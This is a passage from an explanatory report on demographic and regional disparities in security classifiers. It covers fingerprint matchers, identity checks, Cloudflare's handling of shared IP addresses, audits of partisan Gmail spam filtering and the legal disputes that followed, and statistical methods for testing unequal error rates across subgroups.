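Both matchers rejected white people more often. Godbole and colleagues attribute most of the gaps to a few poor images, such as blotted prints. They calculate that Verifinger's gap would disappear if 13 more of the 9,112 comparisons for white people had passed.

Thirteen comparisons out of 9,112 matter here because nearly all of the 9,112 were successful. Verifinger wrongly rejected only about 48 white people, so the calculation removes more than a quarter of their errors and none of the roughly 20 errors for Black people. A fair version would discard poor images from both groups by the same rule and then compare the rest. Even with the 13 corrected, a small gap of about 0.07 percentage points would remain.

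A better reason to doubt Verifinger's gap is that it is close to the limit of what chance could produce. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the number of people in each group, runs from almost zero to 0.4 points. Godbole and colleagues found the gap highly significant because they resampled the same people ten times and treated the results as ten independent measurements. With enough resampling, that method would make almost any gap look significant.

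DeepPrint's gap is far too large to be explained by chance or by the 13 images. Godbole and colleagues conclude that more accurate matchers are less likely to show bias. That is true of these two matchers when the disparity is measured in percentage points, but as a ratio it is about the same in both. The same ambiguity arose in the worked example when attackers disguised themselves. For someone who unlocks a phone with a fingerprint, the gap in points matters more, because 0.2 points is one extra rejection in 500 attempts.

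The ranking was also different in the police records when the matchers searched a database of about 102,000 fingers for people who were not in it. Verifinger wrongly returned a match for 13.5% of white women and 6.8% of Black men. In this kind of search, a false match can link an innocent person to someone else's record, so these errors may be more serious than a failed login.

Poor image quality, often offered as an alternative explanation to bias, can lead to unequal treatment even when the matcher is not at fault. If a sensor takes worse prints of dry skin, or a phone camera underexposes dark skin, the people affected are rejected more often. *A large-scale operational study of fingerprint quality and demographics* (Racz, 2024) examined the prints of almost 16,000 people and found that performance varies to some degree between parts of the population. Where poor image quality causes the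 disparity, the remedy is a better sensor or better instructions, not a new matcher.

Image quality scores can also be misleading. In the police records, women's prints received lower quality scores than men's, yet DeepPrint matched women's prints slightly more accurately. A service that asked people to retake every low-scoring print would inconvenience more women for little benefit. Godbole and colleagues suggest that the quality score may be biased.

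### Volunteers and real applicants

The people in these tests differ from those who use the checks to claim a benefit or open an account. Fatima and colleagues analysed only participants who finished the series, and point out that people who gave up may have been less comfortable with the technology. Marmot rejected about 420 of those who finished. If another 500 people had dropped out, and Marmot would have rejected half of them, its rejection rate would have been 15% instead of 10.5%. The effect on disparities is harder to predict. If older people who struggle with phones were less likely to volunteer or to finish, the study would understate the gap between age groups.

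Other differences could make the real rejection rate lower. A person applying for unemployment benefit has a strong reason to find better light and try again, whereas GSA's volunteers did not know that they had failed. Two attempts would reduce a 10.5% rejection rate to about 1% if the failures were independent, but they probably are not, because someone with a worn licence or a poor camera has the same problem on the second attempt. Retries may therefore help people who failed by chance but not those with a persistent problem. That would lower the overall rejection rate but increase the ratio between groups' rates.

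The two US programmes complement each other. GSA's volunteers used their own phones in their own surroundings, which is closer to real use but makes causes hard to separate. DHS ran its selfie-matching test at a single site with three phone models, which let it compare systems under the same conditions but removed many of the differences in equipment and lighting that might affect some groups more than others.

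Fraud is harder to imitate in a test than honest use. DHS obtained its fake documents with the help of a Homeland Security investigations laboratory, so they may be realistic. But a test uses a fixed set of attacks, while criminals keep trying new ones. A system that protects every group equally against printed photos may not do so against a new kind of fake video. The photo experiments described earlier suggest that resistance to manipulation can differ between groups even when ordinary accuracy does not. None of the volunteer tests measured this difference for a complete identity check.

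Both programmes kept the companies anonymous, which may have encouraged more of them to take part but makes the results less useful. A 2023 GSA document lists six companies that GSA was using for the study, including TransUnion, Socure and Jumio, but doesn't connect any of them to a result. An agency that already uses one of their products cannot tell whether it is the one reported as Marmot or as Hedgehog. Companies can identify themselves when their results are good, so public claims about performance come mostly from those that did well. In the 2025 liveness test, which covered 18 systems, only three companies identified themselves.

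A company's own tests may not fill the gap. *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* (McConvey, 2026) describes a 2026 report by OfDIA, the UK government's digital identity office, that found shortcomings in how identity providers test for demographic differences and in the alternatives they offer to biometric checks. These alternatives matter most to people the software repeatedly rejects. Fatima and colleagues note that the usual alternatives are an in-person visit, which is less convenient, or questions about details such as a birth date and social security number, which a thief can answer more easily.

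## Observations of deployed systems: shared internet addresses and political email

In studies with volunteers, the participants know they are being tested, and the researchers choose the conditions. Observing a system in everyday use avoids both problems, but the observer usually knows less about who the users are and whether each decision was correct. Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, used its own records to check whether those websites treat people differently when they share an internet address. Computer scientists at North Carolina State University had no access to the email filters they wanted to study, so they opened accounts, signed up for campaign emails and counted how many from each US party went to spam.

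### Many subscribers behind one address

Security systems often treat an IP address as evidence about one person, as Telenor's login check did. IPv4, the older kind of address, allows only 4.3 billion values. Registries gave the largest blocks to organisations in North America and Europe decades ago, and by the early 2010s they had no addresses left to allocate. Providers in places where internet use grew later had many customers and few addresses, so many adopted carrier-grade address sharing. Equipment in the provider's network puts hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one address. This is especially common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia.

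A website that blocks a shared address because of one attacker also blocks everyone else who uses it. VPNs also put many users behind one address, but people generally choose to use them. With carrier-grade address sharing, the internet provider decides, and subscribers usually don't know about it.

### How Cloudflare identified shared addresses

In 2025, Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, described a classifier that Cloudflare built to recognise these addresses. To train it, they needed examples with known answers, which providers do not normally publish. They used three sources:

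- Network routes: more than 9,000 measurement devices traced the path to their own public address. If the path went through an address from a range reserved for use inside providers' networks, the device was probably behind a shared address.
- Public records: providers often describe an address's purpose in its registered name, so the researchers searched for terms such as "cgnat". They then checked customer and market reports to confirm that the provider did share addresses.
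- VPN and proxy services: the researchers collected addresses from public directories and by subscribing to several VPNs.

This produced more than 200,000 addresses with carrier-grade sharing, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and almost 900,000 addresses that served a single subscriber. The classifier used measures of how varied each address's traffic was, including the mix of devices and the range of websites visited, and the same measures for neighbouring addresses. Giotsas and Fayed trained it on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. They kept neighbouring addresses in the same part so that the test did not contain near-copies of the training examples.

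The classifier labelled 98% of the test addresses correctly, whereas labelling every address as single-subscriber would have been correct for about 70%. Most of its mistakes were confusing VPNs with carrier-grade sharing. The test covered only addresses with some public trace of how providers used them, so the classifier may be less accurate for providers that keep poor records or in countries with few measurement devices.

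### Similar bot rates and unequal rate limits

Cloudflare scores each web request for how likely it is to come from a bot. Its customers, who own the websites, can use these scores in their own security rules. They can also set rate limits, which restrict an address that sends too many requests in a short time. Giotsas and Fayed compared how bot scoring and rate limiting affected shared addresses and other addresses.

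| Measure | Shared addresses | Other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an address's requests labelled as bots | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Mean share labelled as bots | 7% | 13.1% |
| Relative frequency of rate limiting | 3 | 1 |

The threefold difference came from the customers' rules. The typical shared address had almost the same bot rate as the typical other address. Shared addresses had about half the average bot rate of other addresses, because some of the others carry only bot traffic, while most shared addresses have bot rates below 15%. If customers had limited addresses purely on their bot scores, they would have limited shared addresses about as often as the others, or less.

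Giotsas and Fayed conclude that Cloudflare's bot detection is resilient to bias from address sharing. The bot rates are weaker evidence for this because they include both correct and mistaken labels. Suppose bots really send 2% of requests from a typical shared address and 4% from a typical other address, and the model catches 90% of them from each. The model would then have to mislabel 3.1% of human requests from the shared address and 1.1% from the other to produce the reported medians. Similar bot rates could therefore hide a large difference in false positive rates. Ruling that out would require a sample of requests known to come from people.

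### Traffic volume as an explanation

A rate limit applies one threshold to addresses that serve very different numbers of people. Suppose a website allows 100 requests a minute from each address. A family that sends 30 is well within the limit. Ten strangers who share an address and send 15 each will exceed it, although each sends half as many requests as the family.

Giotsas and Fayed consider this the likely cause, and it fits the figures well. They did not report the most direct test, which would compare shared addresses with ordinary ones that send the same number of requests. If customers limited both kinds equally often, request volume would explain the whole gap.

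Abuse by a few subscribers may also contribute. If one subscriber in 1,000 has an infected device, an address shared by 500 subscribers has a 39% chance of having at least one infected device, compared with 0.1% for an address with one subscriber. A website that restricts the shared address may be right about the infected device, but it also restricts 499 other people. Under either explanation, people are restricted because of what other subscribers on the same address do.

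The threefold figure is based on addresses, so the effect on each person could be smaller or larger. Limiting a family's own address interrupts someone in that family, while limiting a shared address interrupts only the subscribers who are using that website at the time. If the restriction lasts for hours, it may affect many more subscribers.

### How much traffic comes from shared addresses

Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured address sharing using logs from one of the largest content delivery networks, which store copies of web content close to the people who request it. Their method needs only the number of requests each address sends per hour.

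One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly each day. The researchers used Fourier analysis to break each address's traffic into regular waves. They labelled an address "massively shared" if its strongest wave had a 24-hour period and its three strongest waves together explained more than 70% of the variation in its traffic. When they combined traffic from single-subscriber addresses at one US provider, the total consistently met this standard at about 75 subscribers. At providers in Germany, France, Japan and Iran, it took between 45 and 160 subscribers.

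In July 2025, massively shared addresses made up 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses and sent 41% of IPv4 requests. The average shared address therefore sent about 43 times as many requests as the average other address, which supports the traffic volume explanation.

The 1.6% figure for addresses is less reliable than the 41% figure for traffic. In two blocks that were supposed to have one subscriber per address, the method labelled up to 2% of addresses as massively shared. Some of those may really have been shared, for example by an office. But if the false positive rate were 1%, more than half of the addresses labelled as shared would be mistakes. The traffic figure would change much less, because a typical single-subscriber address sends few requests.

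Among consumer internet providers, massively shared addresses accounted for 54% of IPv4 traffic in Asia, 51% in Africa and 50% in South America, compared with 29% in North America and 23% in Europe. In Somalia they accounted for 97% of the traffic, and in Nigeria 83%, mostly from mobile phones.

Figures from Hsu and colleagues help translate Cloudflare's result into a difference between countries, although they did not measure rate limiting. Suppose every request from a shared address is three times as likely to be rate limited as a request from any other address. Shared addresses carry 83% of traffic in Nigeria and 23% in Europe, so the average Nigerian request would be about 1.8 times as likely to be limited as the average European one. The gap between countries is smaller than the gap between types of address because Europe has shared addresses too. It could be wider if more people use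 each shared address in Africa, as Cloudflare's data suggest.

Websites cannot fix the problem just by raising the limit for busy addresses, because these also include web crawlers, automated services and a few very heavy individual users. Massively shared addresses accounted for more than 90% of the traffic from the busiest tenth of addresses in only 17% of countries. A higher limit for all of that tenth would therefore help many bots. Raising the limit only for recognised shared addresses is more precise, but attackers could then get the higher limit by using a shared mobile connection. A technical standard published in May 2026 lets providers declare which of their addresses are shared, but Hsu and colleagues say it is unclear how many will use it.

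The longer-term solution is IPv6, a newer system with enough addresses to make sharing unnecessary, but its spread is also uneven. About half of massively shared IPv4 traffic outside Africa comes from connections that also have IPv6, compared with less than 20% in Africa.

As an operator, Cloudflare could compare addresses worldwide and separate its own scores from its customers' rules, which no outsider could have done. But its records do not show how many people were using an address at once, who they were, or whether a blocked request was legitimate. It cannot tell, for example, whether older people met more limits than younger ones. Cloudflare also sells the bot scores that it found to be unbiased, and outsiders have to take the results largely on trust because its traffic logs are private and it describes its classifier's signals only in broad terms.

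### An outside audit of email filters

Researchers who study an email filter from outside can choose the inputs and publish everything they observe, but they do not see how the filter reached its decisions. The news organisation The Markup (2020) ran an early audit of this kind on Gmail. About 11% of the political emails reached the primary inbox, half went to the promotions folder, and 40% went to spam.

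*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger audit during the 2020 US election. The researchers created 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and subscribed them to emails from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. The researchers left 66 accounts untouched and used the other 36 to test how the filters responded to users' actions.

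In the untouched accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook sent 95.8% of Democratic emails to spam and 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo also sent more Democratic emails to spam, by 14.2 percentage points.

The audit provides good evidence of unequal treatment but a poor estimate of how much wanted email real subscribers lost. Although the accounts had subscribed to every campaign, the emails in their spam folders were not clearly false positives, because Google defines spam as email the user does not want, and nothing after sign-up indicated that these emails were wanted. The accounts were also unlike most people's because they received mail from 236 campaigns of both parties and nobody opened it.

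The large number of emails also makes the results look more precise than they are. Filters classify emails partly by sender, so emails from the same campaign are not independent tests. The emails came from 126 Democratic and 110 Republican campaigns, and those that sent the most could heavily influence the averages. Still, a few unusual campaigns could not easily explain a gap of 59 points.

Iqbal and colleagues then tested whether the emails' content explained the gap. They matched Republican emails with Democratic ones that were similar in ten measurable ways, such as length, number of links and use of capital letters. In separate comparisons, they matched emails by topic, such as fundraising or political issues. Gmail's gap remained above 40 points in every comparison.

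The matching did not cover the senders' reputations. The researchers knew which server had sent each email but did not match on it, because more than 80% of each party's emails came through four large marketing companies, which they thought a filter was unlikely to penalise. Only two of the four companies were the same for both parties. A filter can also penalise a campaign's domain (the part of its email address after the @) without penalising the company that delivers its mail.

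Gmail's treatment of the parties diverged further as the election approached. The share of Republican emails it sent to spam rose, while the Democratic share stayed below 15%. For both parties, the share tended to be higher in weeks when their campaigns sent more email. A heavier flow of campaign mail is a distribution shift, so this pattern resembles a robustness disparity. But campaigns may also have changed whom they emailed as the election approached, which the audit could not detect.

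### What users' actions changed

The other 36 accounts tested three actions, with four accounts on each service for each one. Opening every email made almost no difference on any service. Moving emails between folders had a large effect on Gmail:

| Action in Gmail | Democratic emails sent to spam | Republican emails sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved all inbox emails to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
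| Moved all spam emails to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

Someone who regularly moved campaign emails out of Gmail's spam folder would therefore have received nearly all later ones in their inbox. After the same corrections, the share of emails that Outlook sent to spam fell by only 5 percentage points for Democratic campaigns and 8 for Republican ones. Yahoo's filter also changed little.

Gmail's response reduces the harm, but some inequality remains because Republican subscribers had far more emails to rescue from spam and may not have known to look for them. WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, disputes that rescuing emails works and says Gmail kept filtering them after party staff had repeatedly moved them. The audit's result comes from only four accounts in 2020, so the audit and WinRed could both be right about different senders or periods.

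The researchers also gave the accounts names associated with different ethnic groups and varied the owners' stated age and gender. None of this affected the filtering, which suggests that the filters did not use these details directly. But every account was new and received the same mail, so the result is little evidence of how the filters treat real users, whose correspondence also differs in language, subject and senders.

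### Google's reply and the senders' practices

Google's lawyers replied to the audit in a letter to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law. The language-model filters described earlier judged only the text, but Google (2022) explains that Gmail's filter uses the sender's IP address and domain, whether bulk senders have proved their identity, and what users do with the emails. Google objects that the audit left out these signals, including settings that senders control, and says it applies the same policies to everyone, including emails from its own service YouTube.

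This reply shows how a gap could arise without any political intent, and the researchers also had no reason to suspect a deliberate attempt to influence voters. Shahzad, one of the study's lead authors, told MediaPost that the study showed bias under certain circumstances but not that anyone was trying to sway elections. The reply does not prove that senders' practices caused the gap. Testing that would require comparing the two parties' settings and complaint rates, which Google has the data to do.

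Krebs on Security (2025), a news site, later interviewed two companies that monitor spam traps, which are unused addresses that should receive no campaign email. A sender who reaches many of them has probably bought or harvested a list of addresses. Both companies said that WinRed's emails hit their traps far more often than those of ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. One of the companies, SURBL, runs a blocklist that email services can use to identify untrustworthy senders. WinRed blames such lists for its problems, so both SURBL and WinRed have an interest in the answer. The comparison also dates from 2025 and does not include the total number of emails each platform sent.

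If this explanation is right, subscribers can lose emails they asked for because the sender also emailed people who had not asked. Campaigns that link to the same donation platform may also share its reputation. According to a press report cited by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Google's support staff acknowledged in July 2025 that Gmail had flagged links to the donation platform WinRed as suspicious. A careful campaign that used those links would then have been penalized for what other campaigns did, much as an honest user behind a shared internet address can be penalized for what other users do.

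Recipients' complaints could create a gap even if both parties followed the same practices. Suppose each party sends 100,000 emails, and people mark 0.1% of emails from a party they support as spam and 1% of emails from a party they oppose. If 10% of one party's recipients are opponents, it gets 190 complaints. If 30% of the other party's recipients are opponents, it gets 370. A filter that learns from complaints would then be more likely to mark the second party's emails as spam, even if it used no information about politics.

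Neither poor practices by Republican senders nor political preferences at Google can easily account for all of the 2020 results. The same campaigns were also writing to Outlook and Yahoo users, and those services marked Republican emails as spam less often than Democratic ones. Sender practices could explain this difference only if the three services weighed the same signals differently or had users who complained differently. If the cause was deliberate bias, Microsoft and Yahoo must have favoured Republicans.

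### Complaints, courts and regulators

Within a month of the audit's publication, three Republican committees took it to the FEC. Their complaint, the Republican National Committee's *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022), argued that filtering out Republican emails amounted to an illegal corporate donation to Democrats. The commission's lawyers advised against pursuing it, writing in the *First General Counsel's Report* that Google had credibly described its filter as politically neutral and commercial in purpose. The FEC voted 6–0 to close the case (*MUR #7991*). The vote settled whether the filter was a campaign donation, which depends on purpose, but a filter with a commercial purpose can still make unequal errors.

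The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. Google was then testing a programme that let campaigns bypass the filter, but Fortune (2022) reported that the RNC had not joined. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* reports that the RNC later added that the diversions had stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more email. The timing is suggestive, but one sender's experience cannot show whether the change came from Google or from the sender's own mailings.

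A federal judge in the Eastern District of California dismissed the case in August 2023 but allowed the RNC to amend its complaint (*Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*, 2023). The judge later dismissed the case for good, calling the claims of bad faith "pure speculation". The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in January 2026, reasoning that Google filters email as a service to Gmail's users and that the RNC had said it was not one of them (*Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*, 2026). The court added that making Google liable to senders could discourage useful spam filtering.

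The courts therefore never examined whether Gmail's filter made more errors on Republican emails. The ruling also shows how difficult it can be to challenge a classifier that screens one person to protect another. Senders suffer much of the harm from a false positive, but under this reasoning they have little claim against the company whose filter made the error. The recipients are the company's customers, but they may never learn which emails they missed.

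Regulators took up the issue again in 2025, when the FTC's chairman warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). The letter relied on press reports and public comments and included no new measurements. It did not announce an investigation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Google replied that its filters "apply equally" regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*. Applying the same filters to everyone does not rule out unequal errors, as the theory section showed.

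About two weeks after the letter, Google stopped using an outside blocklist that had been flagging WinRed's emails (Barrabi, 2026, *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*). The article describes a study by the economists Ellis and Powell of two periods of heavy filtering in 2025. During the period that ended with Google's change, first-time donations through WinRed were 75% below normal among Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo users. The economists estimated that Republicans lost 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million over the two periods.

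That works out at more than $800 per missing donation, which seems high for a first gift unless the estimate includes what donors would have given later. Google's decision affected only Gmail, so it does not by itself explain the fall across all three services. The services may have relied on the same blocklist, or something about WinRed's own mailings may have changed. The study suggests that filtering can have large financial effects, but it cannot show whether the filtered emails should have reached the inbox.

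Partisan groups have also begun their own audits. Townhall, a conservative outlet, describes a March 2026 review in which Inbox.GOP examined more than 12,000 emails and reported a serious bias against Republican fundraising. Even a large count of emails in spam folders has the same gap as the 2020 audit unless it also measures senders' practices and recipients' complaints.

### A route past the filter

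In August 2026, Google announced a new way for political campaigns to bypass Gmail's spam filter, starting on September 8. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) lists the conditions. A campaign must register with the FEC or a state or local election authority and pass identity and background checks. It breaks the rules if users mark more than 0.3% of its emails as spam over 14 days.

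Republican strategists welcomed the change. Some Democrats feared that it would help political groups that raise money but spend little of it on campaigns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026). The change reduces false positives, but Gmail users who did not want the emails now have to remove them by hand.

The same complaint limit applies to both parties but may not affect them equally. In the earlier example, the party with 190 complaints per 100,000 emails would stay under the limit of 300, and the party with 370 would exceed it. Opponents could also subscribe to a campaign's emails in order to report them.

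The programme could still produce evidence that the earlier disputes lacked. People rarely complain about emails that are already in their spam folder, so a filter that sends a campaign's emails there collects little information that could show the decision was wrong. Emails from verified campaigns now reach the inbox, where recipients can judge them. If Google published complaint rates by party, with the number of campaigns that joined and the number it removed, outsiders could see whether recipients object more to one party's emails. But those rates would cover only campaigns that chose to join, which are probably among the more careful senders.

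## How to test a security classifier for unequal robustness

Each study described so far measured part of the problem. GSA's test with volunteers, for example, counted rejections by group but did not measure fraud. A fuller test would measure how often the classifier rejects legitimate users and how often it accepts fraudulent ones, for every group and under each condition likely to occur in use.

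### A table of groups and conditions

In an invented example, group A makes up 90% of a login check's honest users and 90% of the people whose accounts thieves attack, and group B makes up the rest of both. The new source is a partner company whose customers have begun to use the same login page.

| Condition | False positives, A | False positives, B | False positives, overall | Missed attacks, A | Missed attacks, B | Missed attacks, overall |
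|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Six months later | 1.2% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 28% | 38% | 29% |
| New source | 1.5% | 4.5% | 1.8% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Under attack (thieves disguise their logins) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 30% | 60% | 33% |

An audit under ordinary conditions would find that the check treats the two groups the same. Once thieves disguise their logins, the check misses 60% of attacks on B and 30% of attacks on A. This gap isn't visible in the overall miss rate of 33%, because nine in ten victims are in A. If B made up only 1% of victims, the check could miss every attack on B and the overall miss rate would still be below 31%.

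The new source harms B in a different way, through false positives, so each cell needs both rates.

Honest users do not disguise anything, so their false positive rates stay the same under attack unless the service lowers its threshold. A tester who expects the service to do that should add a row for it. For all other rows, the tester should use one threshold, chosen beforehand on separate data, because nobody runs a classifier whose threshold is adjusted for each test condition.

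Testing each attack both plain and disguised also helps, because it gives flip rates like those in the photo experiments. Without the disguise, the check catches 80 of the 100 attacks on each group. If the disguise never makes an attack easier to catch, it gets 10 of those 80 past the check in A and 40 in B, so the flip rates are 12.5% and 50%.

The "six months later" row depends on reliable dates, which can be hard to get. Chow and colleagues compared several ways of dating Android apps. Attackers can change the date stored in an app's code, and Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Another common choice is the day someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. For malware published on Google Play in 2023, those dates matched the publication dates no better than random dates did. Chow and colleagues recommend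 using the publication date. They also warn of "temporal luck", where a particular split between training and test periods happens to make a detector look better than it is, so a tester should try several splits. Of the malware datasets they surveyed, 95% violated at least three of their recommendations.

### How many cases each cell needs

Two choices determine how much data a comparison requires. The significance level is the chance of reporting a gap when there is none, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist, usually 80%. To tell apart two error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

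$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Rates to tell apart | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| False positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 honest inputs |
| False positive rates of 1% and 2% | 2,300 honest inputs |
| Missed attacks of 20% and 30% | 290 attacks |
| Missed attacks of 30% and 60% | 40 attacks |

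A large service can easily find 2,300 honest logins per group, but finding enough attacks is harder. If 0.1% of logins are attacks, the service would need about 290,000 of group B's logins to collect 290 attacks, and it would have to detect every attack among them.

Extra data on the larger group, A, only partly makes up for a shortage of data on the smaller group, B. If the false positive rate is 1% for A and 2% for B, a tester with unlimited data on A would still need about 1,500 benign inputs from B to detect the difference.

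Stopping every attack in a small test is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a check stops all 50 attacks that a tester makes on one group. If the true miss rate were $p$, the chance of that result would be $(1-p)^{50}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 5.8%. The test therefore rules out only miss rates above about 5.8% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attacks without a miss.

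Measuring a robustness disparity is harder than measuring an ordinary gap because it compares two changes. Suppose a disguise raises the share of missed attacks from 20% to 30% in group A and from 20% to 40% in group B. With separate samples of plain and disguised attacks, a tester would need about 600 attacks in each of the four samples. If the tester runs the same attacks both plain and disguised, about 200 per group are enough, again assuming that the disguise never makes the classifier catch an attack it would otherwise miss.

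These numbers also assume that the cases are independent. If 2,300 logins come from 230 people who logged in ten times each, many of the errors will be the same error repeated. With a correlation of 0.3 between one person's logins, the sample provides only about as much information as 620 independent logins.

### Group labels and proxies

Many services do not know which groups their users belong to. They can ask a sample of users to volunteer the information, or recruit people for a test as GSA did, though those who agree may differ from those who don't.

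EU law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity and health. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, loosened this restriction for bias testing. Companies that make or use almost any AI system may now process such data to find and correct harmful biases, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

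Two of these conditions could hinder a thorough test. An outside auditor apparently cannot receive the sensitive data, so the company may have to run the auditor's test itself. And a company that has deleted its labels may need to collect them again a year later to check whether a gap has reopened.

A proxy is a substitute for the missing label, such as a browser's language in place of a person's first language. Random mistakes in a proxy make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose the true false positive rates are 1% and 3% in two groups of equal size, and the proxy assigns 80% of each group correctly. The measured rates would be 1.4% and 2.6%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points instead of 2. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 2,100 cases per group instead of 760.

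A tester who knows how often the proxy is wrong, perhaps from a small survey, can correct for its errors. The correction fails if the proxy's errors are related to the classifier's. For example, people who use a browser in their second language may also travel more and therefore face more false alarms. The measured gap could then be too large or too small.

### Rare attacks and uncertain labels

Testers can stage attacks if they can't wait for enough real ones. This doesn't distort the false positive and false negative rates, but testers should calculate precision from the real base rate. The greater risk is that staged attacks differ from real ones. Running the few known real attacks through the same test gives a rough check for this.

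Staged attacks can also accidentally favour one group. Suppose testers develop a disguise by trial and error on A's accounts, and it raises the share of missed attacks to 30% in A and 25% in B. This makes B look safer, although the same effort on B's accounts might have produced a disguise that raised B's rate to 60%. In a fair test, the attacker has the same money, time and number of attempts against each group, and testers report the most successful attack on each. Even then, the result is only a lower limit on the damage, since a better attacker might have done more.

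Wrong labels can make a test show a gap between groups that doesn't exist. Suppose the true false positive rate is 1% in both groups, but 1% of B's supposedly honest logins are undiscovered takeovers. If the classifier catches 80% of these takeovers, the tester counts those detections as false positives, and B's measured rate is about 1.8%. The classifier would seem to flag B's honest users nearly twice as often as A's because it detected real attacks on B's accounts.

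The remedy is for investigators to examine a random sample from each group, including inputs that the classifier allowed, without knowing what it decided. For most services, this sample will be small. A tester can then recalculate the gap under different assumptions about the share of wrong labels. If the conclusion changes when 1% of the labels change, it is unreliable.

### Many comparisons and combined traits

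With eight groups, four conditions and two error rates, a tester might make 64 comparisons, about as many as in GSA's study, and a few would look significant by chance. One solution is to require much stronger evidence for each comparison by dividing the 5% significance level by 64. Telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one then takes about 5,200 cases per group instead of 2,300. Testers can often use fewer cases by looking for gaps in half of the data and then testing only the most worrying ones on the other half.

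Unequal error rates can be harder to detect when they depend on a combination of traits. For example, four groups of equal size might have false positive rates of 1% for young city users, 3% for young rural users, 3% for older city users and 1% for older rural users. Comparing users by age alone or by region alone gives 2% for every group, so a test has to compare all four groups to find the difference.

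Checking every combination of traits by hand soon becomes impossible. A subgroup's definition can require, exclude or ignore each yes-or-no trait, so 14 such traits give $3^{14}$, or almost 4.8 million, possible subgroups, many of which will contain hardly anyone.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, proposed a measure that makes this search more practical. It compares two collections of people and finds the subgroup whose share differs most between them:

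$$\text{MSD} = \max_S \big|\Pr(S \mid \text{first collection}) - \Pr(S \mid \text{second collection})\big|.$$

To look for unequal false positives, a tester can take only honest users and compare those the classifier flagged with those it allowed. Suppose it flags 1% of honest users overall, and two of the subgroups look like this:

| Subgroup | Share of honest users | False positive rate | Share of flagged honest users | Share of allowed honest users | Discrepancy |
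|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40% | 1.5% | 60% | 39.8% | 20.2 points |
| Small | 1% | 11% | 11% | 0.9% | 10.1 points |

The measure ranks the large subgroup as worse off, although members of the small subgroup are more than seven times as likely to face a false alarm. It gives more weight to how many people are affected than to how severely each person is affected.

The false positive scan by Menghani and colleagues gives the opposite ranking. It assumes that every honest user has the same chance of a false alarm, then searches for the subgroup whose errors are least consistent with that assumption. With 100,000 honest users, its score is about 169 for the small subgroup and 44 for the large one. A tester could use the first method to find where the most people are affected and the second to find the most striking exception.

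The scan improves its choice one trait at a time, so it can miss the best answer even though it restarts from random points. It accounts for the number of comparisons with randomization testing. This usually means simulating many datasets in which the classifier treats everyone equally, repeating the whole search on each one, and counting how often the best score is at least as high as the real one.

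Němeček and colleagues used mixed-integer optimisation, a technique that can prove that no other subgroup scores higher. They tested it on US census data with up to 14 traits, some with many possible values, which gave more than five billion subgroups. The solver almost always finished within ten minutes. They excluded subgroups with fewer than ten people. A security test would need a much higher minimum, because one false alarm among ten people gives a false-alarm rate of 10%.

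The main theoretical result is that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of traits, whereas for most older measures it grows exponentially. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by no more than

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2k + \log(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $k$ is the number of yes-or-no traits and $N$ is the size of the smaller collection. With ten traits and 10,000 flagged honest users, the margin at 95% confidence is 14 percentage points. For 20 traits, about 18,000 flagged users would give the same margin.

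The guarantee is of limited help for security. At a false positive rate of 1%, collecting 10,000 flagged honest users takes a million honest users, and even then the margin is a wide 14 points. This is a worst-case limit, though, and in the census experiments the estimates stabilized with far less data than the formula suggests.

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, proved that the worst subgroup this search finds is also the worst by an older measure, which multiplies a subgroup's size by the gap between its flag rate and everyone's. The older measure also has a version for false positives. GerryFair, the program usually used to search with the older measure, defines subgroups by weighted sums of traits. The new method found subgroups of that type that were treated notably worse than those GerryFair found, so GerryFair could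 pass a classifier that exceeds the limit being checked.

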